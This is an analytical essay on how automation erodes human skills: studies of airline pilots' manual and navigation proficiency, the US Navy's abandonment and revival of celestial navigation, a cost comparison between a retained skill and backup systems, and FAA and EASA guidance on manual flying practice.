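Mind-wandering had no significant relationship with errors in hand flying, but it did with performance on the cognitive tasks. Its correlation was 0.56 with navigation errors and 0.76 with the number of stall warnings during the airspeed failure, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two measures rise in perfect step. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the two measures have in common, which is about 31 percent for navigation errors and 58 percent for stall warnings.

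Casner and colleagues think that pilots who let their minds wander while the automation works get out of the habit of following the flight, and so lose the skills they would use to follow it. But a pilot who has always been inattentive would also daydream more and navigate worse, without having lost any skill. The results fit both explanations, and with sixteen people the correlations are also uncertain. By the standard calculation, the 95 percent interval is about 0.09 to 0.83 for the first correlation and about 0.42 to 0.91 for the second.

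### Weakness and loss

On a stricter reading, the experiment found weak skills but did not show that they had faded. Nobody had given these pilots the same test twenty years earlier, so there is no baseline, and there was no control group, such as pilots of similar age who still navigated by VOR every week. A crew from 1975 might also have flown towards a stall if every airspeed indicator had shown the same false reading. The sample was sixteen volunteers who flew one aircraft type, which is a small basis for any claim about the profession.

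A less obvious problem with using this study alone to show that cognitive skills are more fragile is that the pilots had not neglected the two kinds of skill equally. Eleven of the sixteen at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, and two at least sometimes flew with everything off. None ever practised navigating by VOR without the computer's course for reference. Navigation might have suffered more simply because the pilots practised it less.

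The 1971 experiment helps here because its trainees stopped practising everything for the same four months, and their procedural skills declined more than their control of the aircraft. Neither study is conclusive, but they have different weaknesses and their results agree. That seems enough for a regulator to treat the loss of cognitive skills as the greater risk, even if the size of the difference is unknown.

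The reassuring findings on hand-eye skills can't safely be extended to pilots who trained later. Casner and colleagues warn that these findings depend on pilots having mastered the skills in the first place, and that training with less emphasis on basic control and instrument scanning could invalidate them.

### How well hand flying lasts

Other researchers have looked harder at the hand-eye side, with larger samples and more difficult tasks, and found more to worry about.

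Ebbatson tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline just after their regular licence check in the simulator. They had to fly with one engine shut down and without the autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. They intercepted the radio beams that mark the runway centreline and the glidepath, and followed them down in cloud and a shifting crosswind. The reported cloud base was high enough to make a landing seem possible, but the simulated cloud was lower, so every pilot had to fly a missed approach.

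An examiner rated 78 percent of the pilots as meeting the airline's desired standard. The other 22 percent were only "tolerable", meaning that their flying was not necessarily dangerous but should not serve as an example to others. A second examiner independently rated 16 of the flights, and the two agreed closely. None of the pilots had failed the licence check before the experiment, so passing it did not rule out visibly weaker hand flying on a harder task.

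Ebbatson then compared performance with experience. The pilots had between 500 and 17,900 hours of commercial flying, but total hours had no significant relationship with any measure of performance. Pilots who had flown more manual approaches in the previous month held their airspeed more steadily. After allowing for total hours, the correlation between recent manual approaches and variation in airspeed was -0.436. Pilots averaged only three manual approaches a month, yet recent practice accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in steadiness.

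He also measured the pilots' control movements, separating them into slow and fast components. Two pilots can keep an aircraft equally close to the glidepath while one makes a few smooth inputs and the other makes constant corrections and so has less attention to spare. Pilots with more recent practice generally made less vigorous inputs, so a test that records only the flight path could miss some of the effect of disuse.

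There is reason for some caution about these results. Ebbatson tested whether 74 measures of performance were related to recent practice, and 12 of the relationships were statistically significant. Chance would produce about four, so there is probably a real effect, but any one of the weaker results could be due to chance. The pilots also chose, within limits, how often to fly by hand, so those who were good at it may have done it more often.

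*Flying the Needles* (2016), by Haslbeck and Hoermann, avoids part of that problem. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots rather than volunteers, comparing short-haul and long-haul first officers and captains on a raw-data approach in a simulator. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, so they get few landings, largely because of the fleet they work on and not because they dislike hand flying. The long-haul pilots flew less accurately. Fleet was the strongest predictor of performance, and recent practice predicted performance significantly better than total experience, experience on the aircraft type or time since flight school.

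An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) tested 57 Airbus pilots with contrasting levels of practice and training on a 45-minute approach and landing. It found that practice and training affected raw-data flying.

*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reports the harshest grades. Thirty pilots at US airlines flew five manoeuvres during their recurrent training: a take-off, an engine failure at the speed beyond which a take-off must continue, an instrument approach, a missed approach and a holding pattern. They had no briefing and flew without the flight director, autothrottle or map display. A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5. A 4 meant that the pilot had met the standard for an airline transport pilot's licence, a 3 meant minor deviations, promptly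 corrected, and a 2 meant major deviations lasting more than ten seconds.

The pilots' average grades ranged from 3.2 for the take-off to less than 2.4 for the holding pattern, below the licence standard on all five tasks. Holding means flying a racetrack-shaped circuit over a fixed point while waiting to land. Gillen attributes the low grade to lack of practice, since pilots rarely if ever hold by raw data. But holding also takes a good deal of thought, because the pilot has to work out how to enter the circuit, time each leg and allow for the wind. On either explanation, the pilots did worst on the task whose planning the computer has most completely taken over.

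Gillen found no significant difference between pilots of large and small airliners, whereas *Flying the Needles* did, even though a small-airliner pilot may make 12 to 15 landings in the time a large-airliner pilot makes two. He compared only 12 pilots with 18 and used a five-point scale, so he could easily have missed a moderate effect. The large-airliner pilots had also spent more time on older types, which may have offset their lack of recent landings. *Flying the Needles* deserves more weight because its sample was larger and randomly selected.

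Casner and colleagues found 747 pilots' flying "largely intact", while Gillen found the same kind of flying below standard, and much of the difference comes from how they measured it. Casner and colleagues counted deviations large enough to matter in operation, while Gillen compared each manoeuvre with a licence standard and included an engine failure. A pilot who drifts slightly and corrects himself would pass the first test and score a 3 on the second. Anyone setting a competence floor has to choose between these measures before asking whether pilots still meet it.

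### Pilots' judgement of their own skill

Most of Gillen's pilots knew in general terms that their skills had declined. Twenty-six percent strongly agreed that their basic instrument skills had declined over time, and another 53 percent somewhat agreed. In Ebbatson's sample, 77 percent thought that flying a highly automated aircraft had weakened their manual flying.

The pilots were much worse at judging what they could still do. Gillen asked whether they could fly a take-off, an engine failure, an instrument approach and a missed approach using only raw data. All of them agreed, 53 percent strongly and 47 percent somewhat. Their answers did not correlate with their grades, and Gillen concluded that they had "a false sense of confidence".

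That conclusion is a bit stronger than the evidence supports. A pilot who gets a 3 has flown the manoeuvre, though untidily, and nearly half the sample had hedged by choosing "somewhat". The lack of correlation matters more for a regulator. Even if pilots were too modest on average, their answers would be useful if the weakest pilots gave the lowest ratings, but in this sample they did not.

A 1973 study of private and commercial pilots by Hollister and colleagues, reviewed by Gawron, also found no relationship between pilots' performance on three test flights and their assessments of their own skill. Pilots got their highest grades on the parts of flying they practise most, such as the take-off, and their lowest on those they seldom practise, such as stalls.

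Pilots may report how much they practise more reliably than how good they are, since Ebbatson's count of recent manual approaches came from the pilots themselves. But the question has to be specific. In Gillen's survey, more than three-quarters agreed that they practised basic instrument skills often, and 80 percent strongly agreed that they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Neither answer shows whether they had the flight director on. An authority that relies on self-report should at least ask how many times pilots practised, over what period and with what equipment in use, and it should not accept the answers in place of a test.

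### Designing the test

A test of unaided flying has to examine cognitive skills separately, with their own tasks and pass mark. In the navigation test, no one missed an assigned speed, but some pilots misplaced the missed approach point or flew the wrong heading. An examiner who watched only speed would not have noticed those errors. The test should require the pilot to work out where the aircraft is, choose the next step and diagnose a fault that no warning system has identified. The other crew member should not volunteer the answer, at least during the part that measures one person's skill.

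Written tests cost little and can reveal gaps in what pilots know, but a good score is poor evidence that a pilot can apply the knowledge in the air. Casner, Heraldez and Jones gave sixty pilots ten questions from the FAA's knowledge test for private pilots, and the average score was 74.8 percent. Hollister's pilots also took written quizzes, and their scores had no relationship with how well they flew.

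The test should also include some tasks that require pilots to think and work the controls at the same time. In a 1967 study of 176 military pilots, also in Gawron's review, Caines and Danoff compared those who flew only to stay proficient with those who had regular flying duties. The first group had more deficiencies, which were most numerous in tasks that required a pilot to process information quickly while moving the controls. Testing the two skills separately could miss that weakness.

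Tests of which skills have faded should be done in a simulator, because practising manual flying on a real flight can be dangerous. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 whose crew decided to fly the approach to East Midlands airport by hand in fairly good weather. After an error with the flight director, they switched it off, lost too much speed and struck the tail on the runway. He found several similar incidents in British records, often involving very experienced pilots who were soon due for a simulator check and seem to have been practising for it in the aircraft.

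An authority also shouldn't assume that monitoring the automation preserves the skill. All sixteen 747 pilots worked under procedures that require crews to monitor the computer, and fifteen made at least one navigation error without it. The correlations with mind-wandering leave open the possibility that attentive monitoring helps. Casner and colleagues recommend investigating this, but they doubt that people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails. They also think that hand-flying to the flight director's commands probably isn't enough to keep instrument scanning sharp. Until someone shows otherwise, an airline that counts monitoring as practice is relying on attention that seems to lapse.

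None of these experiments gives an interval after which an airline pilot's cognitive skills become inadequate. A recent proposal shows how easily one can be derived anyway. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) sets out a training programme and models skill with the formula R(t) = R(0)e^(-λt), where R(t) is the skill remaining after time t without practice and λ is the rate of forgetting. It sets the minimum at 80 percent of the original level and estimates λ from a decline of about 30 percent in cognitive skills over four months without practice, a figure it attributes to Casner and colleagues.

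They report no such decline. Their pilots were still flying and took the test only once. Both numbers appear in their paper, but the four months come from the 1971 experiment, and the 30 percent is the share of variation in navigation errors that mind-wandering accounted for. Under the formula, the supposed decline gives a rate of about 0.089 a month, so skill would fall to the 80 percent minimum after two and a half months. A regulator could write that interval into a rule and cite a peer-reviewed article for it, even though nobody has measured the decline it is based on.

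## Choosing between a retained skill and a second system

Evidence that a skill fades doesn't by itself justify keeping it up. The tool may fail too rarely to make practice worthwhile, or a second machine may do the job better than a person out of practice. Celestial navigation with a sextant illustrates this choice well because the US Navy gave up the skill, then brought it back within about twenty years.

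### How a sextant sight works

At any moment, each star is directly above one point on the Earth's surface. An observer at that point sees the star 90 degrees above the horizon. The star appears one degree lower for every 60 nautical miles the observer moves away, because a nautical mile is very nearly one minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree) along the Earth's surface. The observer can therefore calculate the distance to the point beneath a star from the star's height. If the star is 50 degrees above the horizon, it is 40 degrees short of overhead, so the point beneath it is 2,400 nautical miles away.

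Everyone who measures that height at that moment is somewhere on a circle of that radius. The circle is far too large to draw on a working chart, so navigators compare two heights instead. The navigator first assumes a position close to where the ship ought to be, judging by its course and speed since the last known position (dead reckoning). An almanac gives the point beneath the star at that second. The height that the star would have from the assumed position then follows from a formula:

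sin H = sin L × sin d + cos L × cos d × cos t

H is the computed height, L is the latitude of the assumed position, d is the latitude of the point beneath the star, and t is the difference in longitude between those two points.

Suppose L is 30 degrees north, d is 20 degrees north, and the star is 40 degrees to the west. The formula gives a height of 52 degrees 36 minutes. The navigator measures the actual height with the sextant, corrects for instrument error, the bending of light in the air and the height of the deck, and gets 52 degrees 43 minutes. The star is seven minutes higher than calculated, so the ship is seven nautical miles closer to the point directly beneath the star than the navigator assumed.

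The same quantities give the star's direction, which in this example is slightly south of due west. The navigator measures seven miles from the assumed position in that direction and draws a line at right angles to it. The ship is somewhere on this line of position, which is a short piece of the large circle. A second star in a different direction gives a line that crosses the first. A third star provides a check, because if the three lines don't meet at a point, there is an error.

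The method also needs accurate time. The Earth turns one minute of arc every four seconds, so a clock that is four seconds wrong shifts the ship's calculated longitude by one minute of arc. That is one nautical mile at the equator and half a nautical mile at 60 degrees of latitude. A clock that is a minute wrong causes an error of 15 nautical miles at the equator. A crew that takes its time from the satellite receiver needs a separate clock, or the same failure will make the backup unreliable too.

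A skilled navigator using celestial sights can fix a ship's position to within about 1.5 miles, an instructor at the US Naval Academy told Military Times, while satellite positioning is accurate to within feet. An error of 1.5 miles hardly matters in the middle of an ocean, but it makes the fix useless in a channel 300 yards wide, so the crew has to steer by landmarks, radar and the depth of the water.

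Star sights need a clear sky and a visible horizon, so navigators can usually take them only at twilight. By day they can use the sun, but each sight gives only one line of position, and they must wait some hours for the sun to move far enough to give a useful second one. After three overcast days, a navigator without electronics is relying on three days of dead reckoning.

### The Navy's cut and its reversal

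The US Naval Academy, which trains future officers, taught celestial navigation for more than a century. The Global Positioning System (GPS) had all its satellites in service by 1995. A curriculum review began the next year, and its committee judged the required course in celestial navigation outdated. After consulting the commanders of Navy ships, the superintendent cut the course in 1998 and added lessons in computer navigation.

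Accounts disagree about how much celestial navigation the Naval Academy kept teaching after 1998. TheBlaze's *There was a stir when the Naval Academy stopped teaching* (2015) recalls a New York Times explanation from the time of the cut that midshipmen would still learn to use the sextant but would let a computer do the arithmetic. Military Times likewise reports that some lessons continued after 1998 but ended within years. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's announcement of the subject's return, gives 2006 as the year the Academy removed it.

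These accounts fit together if 1998 ended the full course and 2006 ended what remained. The Navy's date is the best authority for the second step, and it matches what happened in the fleet. A Navy spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator that the service dropped celestial navigation in 2006 both as a core competency and as part of its training. The decline had started well before that. A master chief quartermaster quoted in Naval Today's *USS Bonhomme Richard sailors navigate by the stars* says that the Navy took the subject out of ship inspections and enlisted rating exams in the mid-1990s. (Quartermasters are the enlisted sailors who specialise in navigation.)

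| Year | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-1990s | Ship inspections and quartermaster exams drop the subject |
| 1998 | The Academy cuts the full course but keeps some instruction |
| 2000 | University officer-training units (ROTC) stop teaching it |
| 2006 | The Academy removes it, and training in the fleet ends |
| 2011 | Training returns for navigators and assistant navigators of surface warships |
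| 2015 | The Navy restores it to the list of core competencies for officers, and the Academy adds three hours of lessons |
| 2016 | Planned start of new training for enlisted quartermasters |

The Navy carried out the enlisted plan. By 2020, celestial navigation was one of four parts of the eight-week quartermaster school, according to *Quartermaster A School Prepares Sailors for Navigation* (2020), published by the US military's media service, DVIDS.

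The Navy had changed its view of how GPS might fail, although GPS had not broken down in the meantime. The Academy instructor who gave Military Times the 1.5-mile figure said that the service had moved away from celestial navigation because computers are great, but "there's no backup". Press accounts stressed cyberattack, but Arneson says that cyber threats aren't the most likely cause of a failure, since electrical faults, worn equipment or a satellite malfunction could also leave a ship without GPS. The cause matters when choosing a backup, because a second radio system may keep working through jamming, while a sextant also works when the ship loses electricity.

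The hazard wasn't new in 2015 either. In *Manual Procedures As Protection Against Cyber Threats*, Lin (2015) recalls a surprise exercise that the Joint Chiefs of Staff held in 1997, a year before the Academy cut its course. The exercise exposed serious weaknesses in military computer systems. A Navy captain on the Joint Staff told Lin that when he returned to sea, he would start by drilling his cruiser's crew in working without electronics. Whatever the Academy's committee made of such warnings, it made its choice when GPS was new and impressive and nobody had much experience of losing it.

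### Whether three hours gives a usable skill

The lessons that returned to the Academy in 2015 took up three hours of an advanced navigation course for third-year students, with slides, a textbook, homework and tests. An Academy spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator that midshipmen learn the theory, "but they do not learn to use the sextant". One of the students, quoted in HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*, thought that learning to use the instrument in the field could fill a year of classes.

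Three hours of theory is therefore not enough to teach a usable skill. The Navy's school for surface officers at Newport, Rhode Island, was then giving the subject 26 hours, including sextant practice and the full calculation. Even 26 hours is modest for a task with so many steps, several of which are the kind of procedure people forget fastest.

Nearly 600 midshipmen get more training on summer cruises in small vessels. Arneson says they finish with "a practical understanding of the benefits" of celestial navigation, which is a good deal less than being able to fix a position. The strongest exception is the offshore sailing team, which raced to Bermuda using GPS only until the boats were 50 miles offshore, then navigated by the stars.

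The short course may still be worth teaching for other reasons. An officer who knows roughly how the method works can ask a navigator to check the GPS against a star. The lessons also put the subject back in the timetable. One of the teachers told Military Times that the Academy was "just baby-stepping it" and could expand. But an authority shouldn't count those three hours as a backup, because most of the officers who had taken the course would not be able to work out the ship's position if the satellites failed.

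The Navy now puts most of its effort into training the people who would do the work. The U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* describes the Newport course for navigators and assistant navigators in mid-2026, when it lasted seven weeks, up from five in 2025. Students take noon sights of the sun with a sextant, learn the constellations in a planetarium and practise fixing a position by radar on paper charts. The commander of the surface forces has also ordered every ship that crosses an open ocean to practise celestial navigation on the way.

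This is a sensible division of labour, because a ship needs only a few people who can take a sight. It's harder to say how good those few are. The Navy reports a 17 percent increase in pass rates among enlisted students since the course grew longer, but that measures only performance at the school. An instructor says that graduates brag of navigating 3,000 miles without GPS, but he doesn't say how far off their fixes were.

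### The Coast Guard Academy and merchant officers

The US Coast Guard Academy made a similar cut and reversed it sooner. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, cadets once took separate semester-long courses in coastal and celestial navigation. The academy merged these into one semester, then dropped celestial navigation from 2005 to 2008 before returning it to the first-year and final-year courses. The academy's spokesman gave Military Times a slightly different account in 2015, saying the dedicated course had ended about ten years earlier but some classroom theory had remained. In both accounts the separate course never came back, and the U.S. Coast Guard Academy's *Nautical Science Curriculum* lists none today, though the first-year navigation course includes a planetarium visit.

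The Coast Guard has one advantage over the Navy, the sailing ship *Eagle*, where a week of navigating by sextant probably teaches cadets more than slides do. On a passage towards the Caribbean in 2013, her navigator switched off all the electronic navigation and left the cadets to cover more than 600 miles with a sextant (Maritime Professional, *Coast Guard Cadets Navigate 'Eagle' by Sextant*, 2013). Cadets were again using sextants aboard her in the Atlantic in May 2026 (DVIDS, *Coast Guard Academy cadets learn celestial navigation at sea*, 2026).

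Cadets tend to stop practicing once they become officers. Coast Guard policy requires the service's largest classes of ship to "maintain proficiency in the art of celestial navigation". But according to the U.S. Naval Institute's article, most sextants get more attention during the annual property inventory than they get from watch officers.

An international treaty, the Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW), covers merchant officers. Its code requires deck officers to be able to use celestial bodies to determine the ship's position. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency uses the same wording in *MIN 653 Deck Oral Exam Syllabus Amendment 1 2024* (2024).

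The American test for this requirement, set out in Massachusetts Maritime Academy's *NVIC Method*, shows what a usable skill looks like. During a single twilight, the candidate measures the heights of three stars and records the time of each sight. Each height must be within two minutes of arc of the assessor's, which corresponds to two nautical miles on the chart. In a separate exercise, the candidate plots three lines of position and may use almanac and calculation software. Allowing software is reasonable if the danger is jamming, because a laptop will still work, but less so if the ship loses power for long enough to drain the battery. Officers whose certificates limit them to waters near the coast don't have to take the test, which fits what a sextant is useful for.

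The requirement may not last, because the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that administers the convention, is revising it. IMO's *Template and additional information for the submission of proposals for phase 2* (2025) lists more than 400 agreed gaps in the existing text, and the entries on celestial navigation differ. One would delete every reference to celestial navigation and sextants. Others would modernise the training or have the code take account of navigation software. Another would put more emphasis on accurate position fixing and on awareness of jamming and spoofing (the broadcasting of false signals). It would be odd to add that emphasis while deleting a position-fixing method that no transmitter can disturb.

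The proposed deletion would also remove the use of the sun and stars to check the compass, which is a separate and easier skill. The navigator compares a compass bearing of the sun with the calculated bearing to find the compass error, and doesn't need a sextant. The check is useful even when the satellites are working perfectly, so the case for keeping it doesn't depend on how often they fail. Two of the listed gaps concern the need for celestial training to take compass errors into account, which may turn out to be the compromise.

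The amount of celestial navigation training still needed is undecided. *IMO Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping (HTW 12)*, by the ship certifier DNV, lists it among the open questions from a February 2026 meeting. The Nautical Institute's *IMO STCW Review* (2026) lists the main provisional results from March, which don't include celestial navigation. The most prominent result is that simulator training may replace up to three months of the sea time required for a first certificate. The institute expects no part of the revision to be final until summer 2030, with adoption late that year.

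### How often the satellites fail a ship

A navy or shipping regulator making this choice first needs to know how often ships lose satellite positioning. The practical danger is jamming or spoofing around a particular ship. Shutdowns of the whole satellite system have so far told planners little about this risk. In 2015 Military Times noted, citing the US government's GPS website, that GPS had never been shut off.

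That danger is growing. IALA is the international body for lighthouses, buoys and other aids to navigation. Its *Report on the Workshop on future Radionavigation and Radiocomunication technologies* (2026) records the conclusions of 78 specialists from 24 countries who met in Edinburgh that February. They described a "significant increase in navigational risk" from satellite interference and from spoofing of the Automatic Identification System, which ships use to broadcast their identity and position to one another. Their finding is a reason to take the problem seriously, but it doesn't give a rate, so a shipowner can't tell from it whether to expect one loss of position a year or one in fifty years.

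Where ships encounter interference matters as well as how many ships it affects worldwide. Satellite signals use frequencies that travel roughly in straight lines, so a jammer on shore can't reach far beyond the horizon. By the usual rule of thumb, a transmitter 100 metres up can reach an antenna 25 metres above the sea about 33 nautical miles away. Shore-based jamming is therefore worst in straits, harbour approaches and coastal waters, where a sextant position accurate to 1.5 miles is least useful. A ship in mid-ocean can use a sextant properly but is much less likely to need it, unless an opponent has put a jammer on a ship or an aircraft. That possibility is probably the best argument for treating navies and merchant fleets differently.

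A jammed receiver usually raises an alarm, but a spoofed one shows a false but believable position, so navigators need a separate way to check it. A star sight would expose a position that was ten miles off, but not one that was half a mile off, because the sight itself may be off by more than that.

### The second systems

An inertial navigation system works in any weather, and nobody can jam it. But it adds up the ship's movements from a known starting point, so small errors accumulate. A system that drifts by a mile an hour becomes less accurate than a good star sight after about an hour and a half, and is 24 miles out after a day. One that drifts by a mile a day costs much more, but stays more accurate than a star sight for a day and a half. Navigators can also use the two together, taking a star sight to reset an inertial system that has drifted.

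Ground-based radio avoids the drift. The best-known proposal is eLoran, an updated form of a long-range system called Loran. Powerful stations on land send low-frequency pulses, and a receiver times their arrival, as it does with satellite signals. The pulses are far stronger than satellite signals at the receiver and use a different part of the spectrum, so a GPS jammer doesn't affect them. eLoran works under cloud and, with local corrections, can be accurate enough for a harbour approach. But ships can use it only where governments pay for the stations. The US switched off its older Loran network in 2010, a year before the Navy resumed teaching its navigators celestial navigation.

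A newer system called ranging mode, or R-mode, also uses signals from the ground. DNV's *The IMO sub-committee on navigation, communications, search and rescue (NCSR 13)* reports that an IMO committee has finished draft standards for shipboard receivers. The drafts go to the IMO's safety committee for approval in December 2026. The standards would cover only the receivers, so coastal states would still have to transmit the signals.

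Satellite navigation has made many VOR radio beacons redundant, and the FAA has been closing some of them. But it is deliberately keeping enough as a backup that an aircraft that loses its satellite signal over most of the US can still reach a suitable airport within 100 nautical miles and land there. Much of the burden of maintaining this backup falls on the public rather than on pilots' training time.

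Even so, a second system doesn't always remove the need for a skill. Many airliners' computers can use the beacons automatically, but if the computer fails, the pilot has to follow them by hand. Only one of the sixteen 747 pilots in Casner's study did that without an error. An authority that buys a technical backup should ask who will have to operate it and what other equipment will still be working at the time.

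### The decision as an inequality

The choice comes down to a comparison of costs. Let p be the number of times a year that a ship can expect to lose the tool for long enough to matter, H the average harm that the skill would avert on each occasion, and C the yearly cost of keeping the skill in practice. The skill is worth keeping if

p × H > C

and if no technical backup would avert the same harm for less than C.

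The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that a serious grounding costs $50 million, and that when a ship loses satellite positioning, a star sight would prevent a serious grounding one time in a hundred, after allowing for cloud and for crews who would have managed by dead reckoning anyway. H is then $500,000. Having two officers each practice for 75 hours a year, at $100 an hour, costs $15,000 a year. The skill pays for itself if p is above 0.03, or one loss of satellite positioning in about 33 years.

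The result can change with the route and the equipment. In the last two rows of the table, the ship already carries an inertial system that would prevent 90 percent of the harm, so the skill can prevent only the remaining 10 percent.

| Illustrative ship | Losses of position a year | Harm the skill averts a year | Cost of practice a year | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet ocean route, no backup | 0.02 | $10,000 | $15,000 | Drop |
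| Exposed route, no backup | 0.2 | $100,000 | $15,000 | Keep |
| Exposed route, inertial system aboard | 0.2 | $10,000 | $15,000 | Drop |
| Warship in contested waters, inertial system aboard | 2 | $100,000 | $15,000 | Keep |

The result in the third row depends heavily on the two systems failing independently. If a power failure or cyberattack disabled both the inertial system and the satellite receiver in more than 15 percent of cases, the skill would again be worth its $15,000 cost.

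The condition about technical backups is easy to misapply, because cost alone can decide between a backup and the skill only if both avert the same harm. Suppose the ship in the second row could keep the skill for $15,000 a year or lease an inertial system for $40,000. The inertial system also works under cloud and close to shore, so it might prevent a grounding in three losses out of a hundred instead of one. It would then avert $300,000 of harm a year, for a net gain of $260,000, compared with $85,000 for the skill.

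People who argue for the skill tend to overstate H by counting every accident that involved too much trust in electronics. The U.S. Naval Institute's article lists several groundings of this kind, but a sextant would have helped in few of them. When the minesweeper USS *Guardian* struck a reef in the Philippines in 2013, a principal cause was a digital chart that showed the reef in the wrong place. A perfect star sight would have agreed with the GPS without revealing the chart error. In the 2009 grounding of the cruiser USS *Port Royal*, the Navy's investigators concluded that the crew had enough working sensors and visible cues to avoid the accident, so they needed to use those rather than a sextant.

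The cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground off Nantucket in 1995, is a better example. Its GPS had lost its signal and was continuing by dead reckoning, and nobody on the bridge noticed. When it grounded, the ship was about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. A single good celestial sight during the passage from Bermuda could have revealed an error of that size. So could a closer look at the receiver, or a check against the buoys and the depth of the water near the coast. Either would have taken less effort than keeping up celestial navigation, so H should include only the harm that these easier checks would miss.

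The inequality also leaves out the difficulty of restoring a skill after dropping it. After the Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation, fewer people could teach it each year. Aboard the assault ship *Bonhomme Richard*, the master chief was the only quartermaster who had learned it in a classroom, and he taught the others himself. A private foundation that had kept in touch with the old instructors, in case the country needed them, closed in 2002 after most of them had died. The Naval Academy was lucky that the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject and could share its materials.

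An authority that drops a skill can insure against this at little cost by keeping a few instructors in practice. With the same illustrative prices, keeping two officers in practice on each of 100 ships costs $1.5 million a year, while keeping ten instructors in practice costs $75,000. If the risk rose, each instructor could teach a 26-hour course to twenty officers, which would train two for every ship. Those officers would still need some weeks of clear twilights at sea before anyone should rely on them. A merchant fleet could probably wait that long, but a navy might not be able to, because it could lose its satellites on the first day of a war.

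## Writing the requirement

An authority that decides to keep a skill has to write a requirement that people can follow and others can check. Aviation regulators have used advice to airlines, compulsory training, recency rules and, for one small group of pilots, a test both with and without the autopilot. The exact wording matters because a pilot can meet some of the binding rules while the autopilot does most of the flying.

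### Guidance on manual flying

The first of the recent documents is the FAA's safety alert 13002, *Manual Flight Operations*, dated 4 January 2013. An analysis of data from normal flights, incidents and accidents had found an increase in manual-handling errors. The FAA warned that continuous use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover quickly when the aircraft gets into trouble. It encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand, for example when the workload is low.

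The alert doesn't specify an amount of practice, a standard or a deadline. The FAA recommended only that managers, instructors and crews become familiar with the alert's content and work together to put it into policy and training. An airline could follow that recommendation by adding a paragraph to its manual.

The FAA also suggested that pilots practise hand flying outside RVSM airspace, the band between 29,000 and 41,000 feet where aircraft cruise only 1,000 feet apart vertically and crews normally use the autopilot to hold altitude. The suggestion is sensible, but pilots who follow it get no hand-flying practice on passenger flights at the height where the Air France 447 crew lost control. They have to get that practice in a simulator.

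The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed in April 2013 with bulletin 2013-05, *Manual Flight Training and Operations*. EASA based it on recent studies and its own survey of cockpit automation, and cited the FAA's alert as similar advice. Every page carries the notice "Recommendations are not mandatory." EASA encouraged airlines to identify good opportunities for manual flying, describe the conditions in their manuals and agree them with the national authority. Unlike the FAA's alert, the bulletin also proposed that airlines use recorded flight data to see whether manual flying changed the number, size and pattern of deviations from their usual precision, and adjust their policies accordingly.

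In May 2017 the FAA issued a longer alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (number 17007). The FAA had just added manually flown manoeuvres to the compulsory training for airline pilots, and had asked an advisory committee, the Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ACT ARC), what else pilots needed. The committee proposed in its Recommendation 16-9 that the FAA publish guidance, and the FAA based the alert on the committee's work. The alert also lists the simulator study by Casner and colleagues as related reading, so it has the clearest link to the experiments on fading skills.

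The FAA published Advisory Circular 120-123, *Flightpath Management*, in November 2022. It drew on the PARC/CAST working group's 2013 report, which had recommended better guidance on automation, and on further proposals from ACT ARC. The circular covers mental skills more fully than the 2017 alert did. It adds instrument scanning, problem solving and managing unexpected situations to the FAA's list of fundamentals, and these are much closer to what the 747 pilots in Casner's study found difficult. The FAA also acknowledged that an airline can require automation so often that its pilots lose the skill of flying without it. It wants airlines whose long-haul crews carry spare pilots to have a specific policy for giving those pilots regular time at the controls.

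None of these documents names Air France 447. They cite flight data, surveys, studies and accidents in general. The BEA published its final report on the crash in 2012, a few months before the first alert, so the accident may well have influenced the guidance, but calling the guidance a response to it relies on the timing. The stated reasons are arguably better, since a pattern across many flights is a sounder basis for general advice than one disaster.

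EASA's revised bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (June 2025), refers airlines to the FAA's circular but differs from it on one point. The FAA encourages pilots to occasionally hand-fly whole departures and arrivals, and potentially a whole flight. EASA wants airlines to make "a careful assessment" of the conditions before they allow manual practice with passengers aboard. EASA also dropped its earlier advice that airlines agree those conditions with the national authority, and decided that the concern did not justify a Safety Directive, which would have been binding.

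The revised bulletin repeats, almost word for word, a 2013 statement that policies on manual flying "vary significantly across Europe". Some require full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. If that is still true, airlines' policies are not much more alike after twelve years of guidance. But EASA may have copied the sentence without checking it, in which case the bulletin is not evidence about current policies.

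Guidance of this kind can fail without anyone noticing. The FAA planned to send a one-time electronic survey to the heads of the responsible departments at airlines and charter companies, asking how they had used the 2017 alert. From such a survey, the FAA could learn what companies put in their manuals, but it would be much less likely to learn how often their pilots fly by hand.

### The dispute over quotas

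The FAA first advised airlines against practice quotas, such as ten hours a month, in its 2017 alert, which said to avoid them "unless based on scientific evidence". In 2022 the FAA changed this to "validated scientific evidence". It didn't explain what would count as validation, but the added word presumably rules out a single correlation from one airline.

In the same passages, the FAA also advises against blanket statements that pilots shall never fly manually at night or shall always do so in clear daylight, because either would take the decision away from the captain. In 2017 it wrote that the captain "must use good judgment", and in 2022 it changed "must" to "should", which suits a document without legal force. So the FAA has two separate objections to quotas. Nobody has shown what the number should be, and even if better evidence settled that, a number would still interfere with the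 captain's judgment.

The case for a quota is that it is clear and enforceable. An inspector can compare a pilot's record with a number, but has no such check on a captain's judgement. In *FAA SAFO Guidance to Manual flying proficiency*, a thread on an anonymous pilots' forum, a poster expects cost-conscious operators to give pilots only what they need to pass a check, and wants regulators to set mandatory minimum times for manual flight at each stage of training and checking. An anonymous post is weak evidence of what airlines do, but the incentive it describes is real. Simulator time is expensive, and a training manager can defend a legal minimum in a budget meeting more easily than a recommendation.

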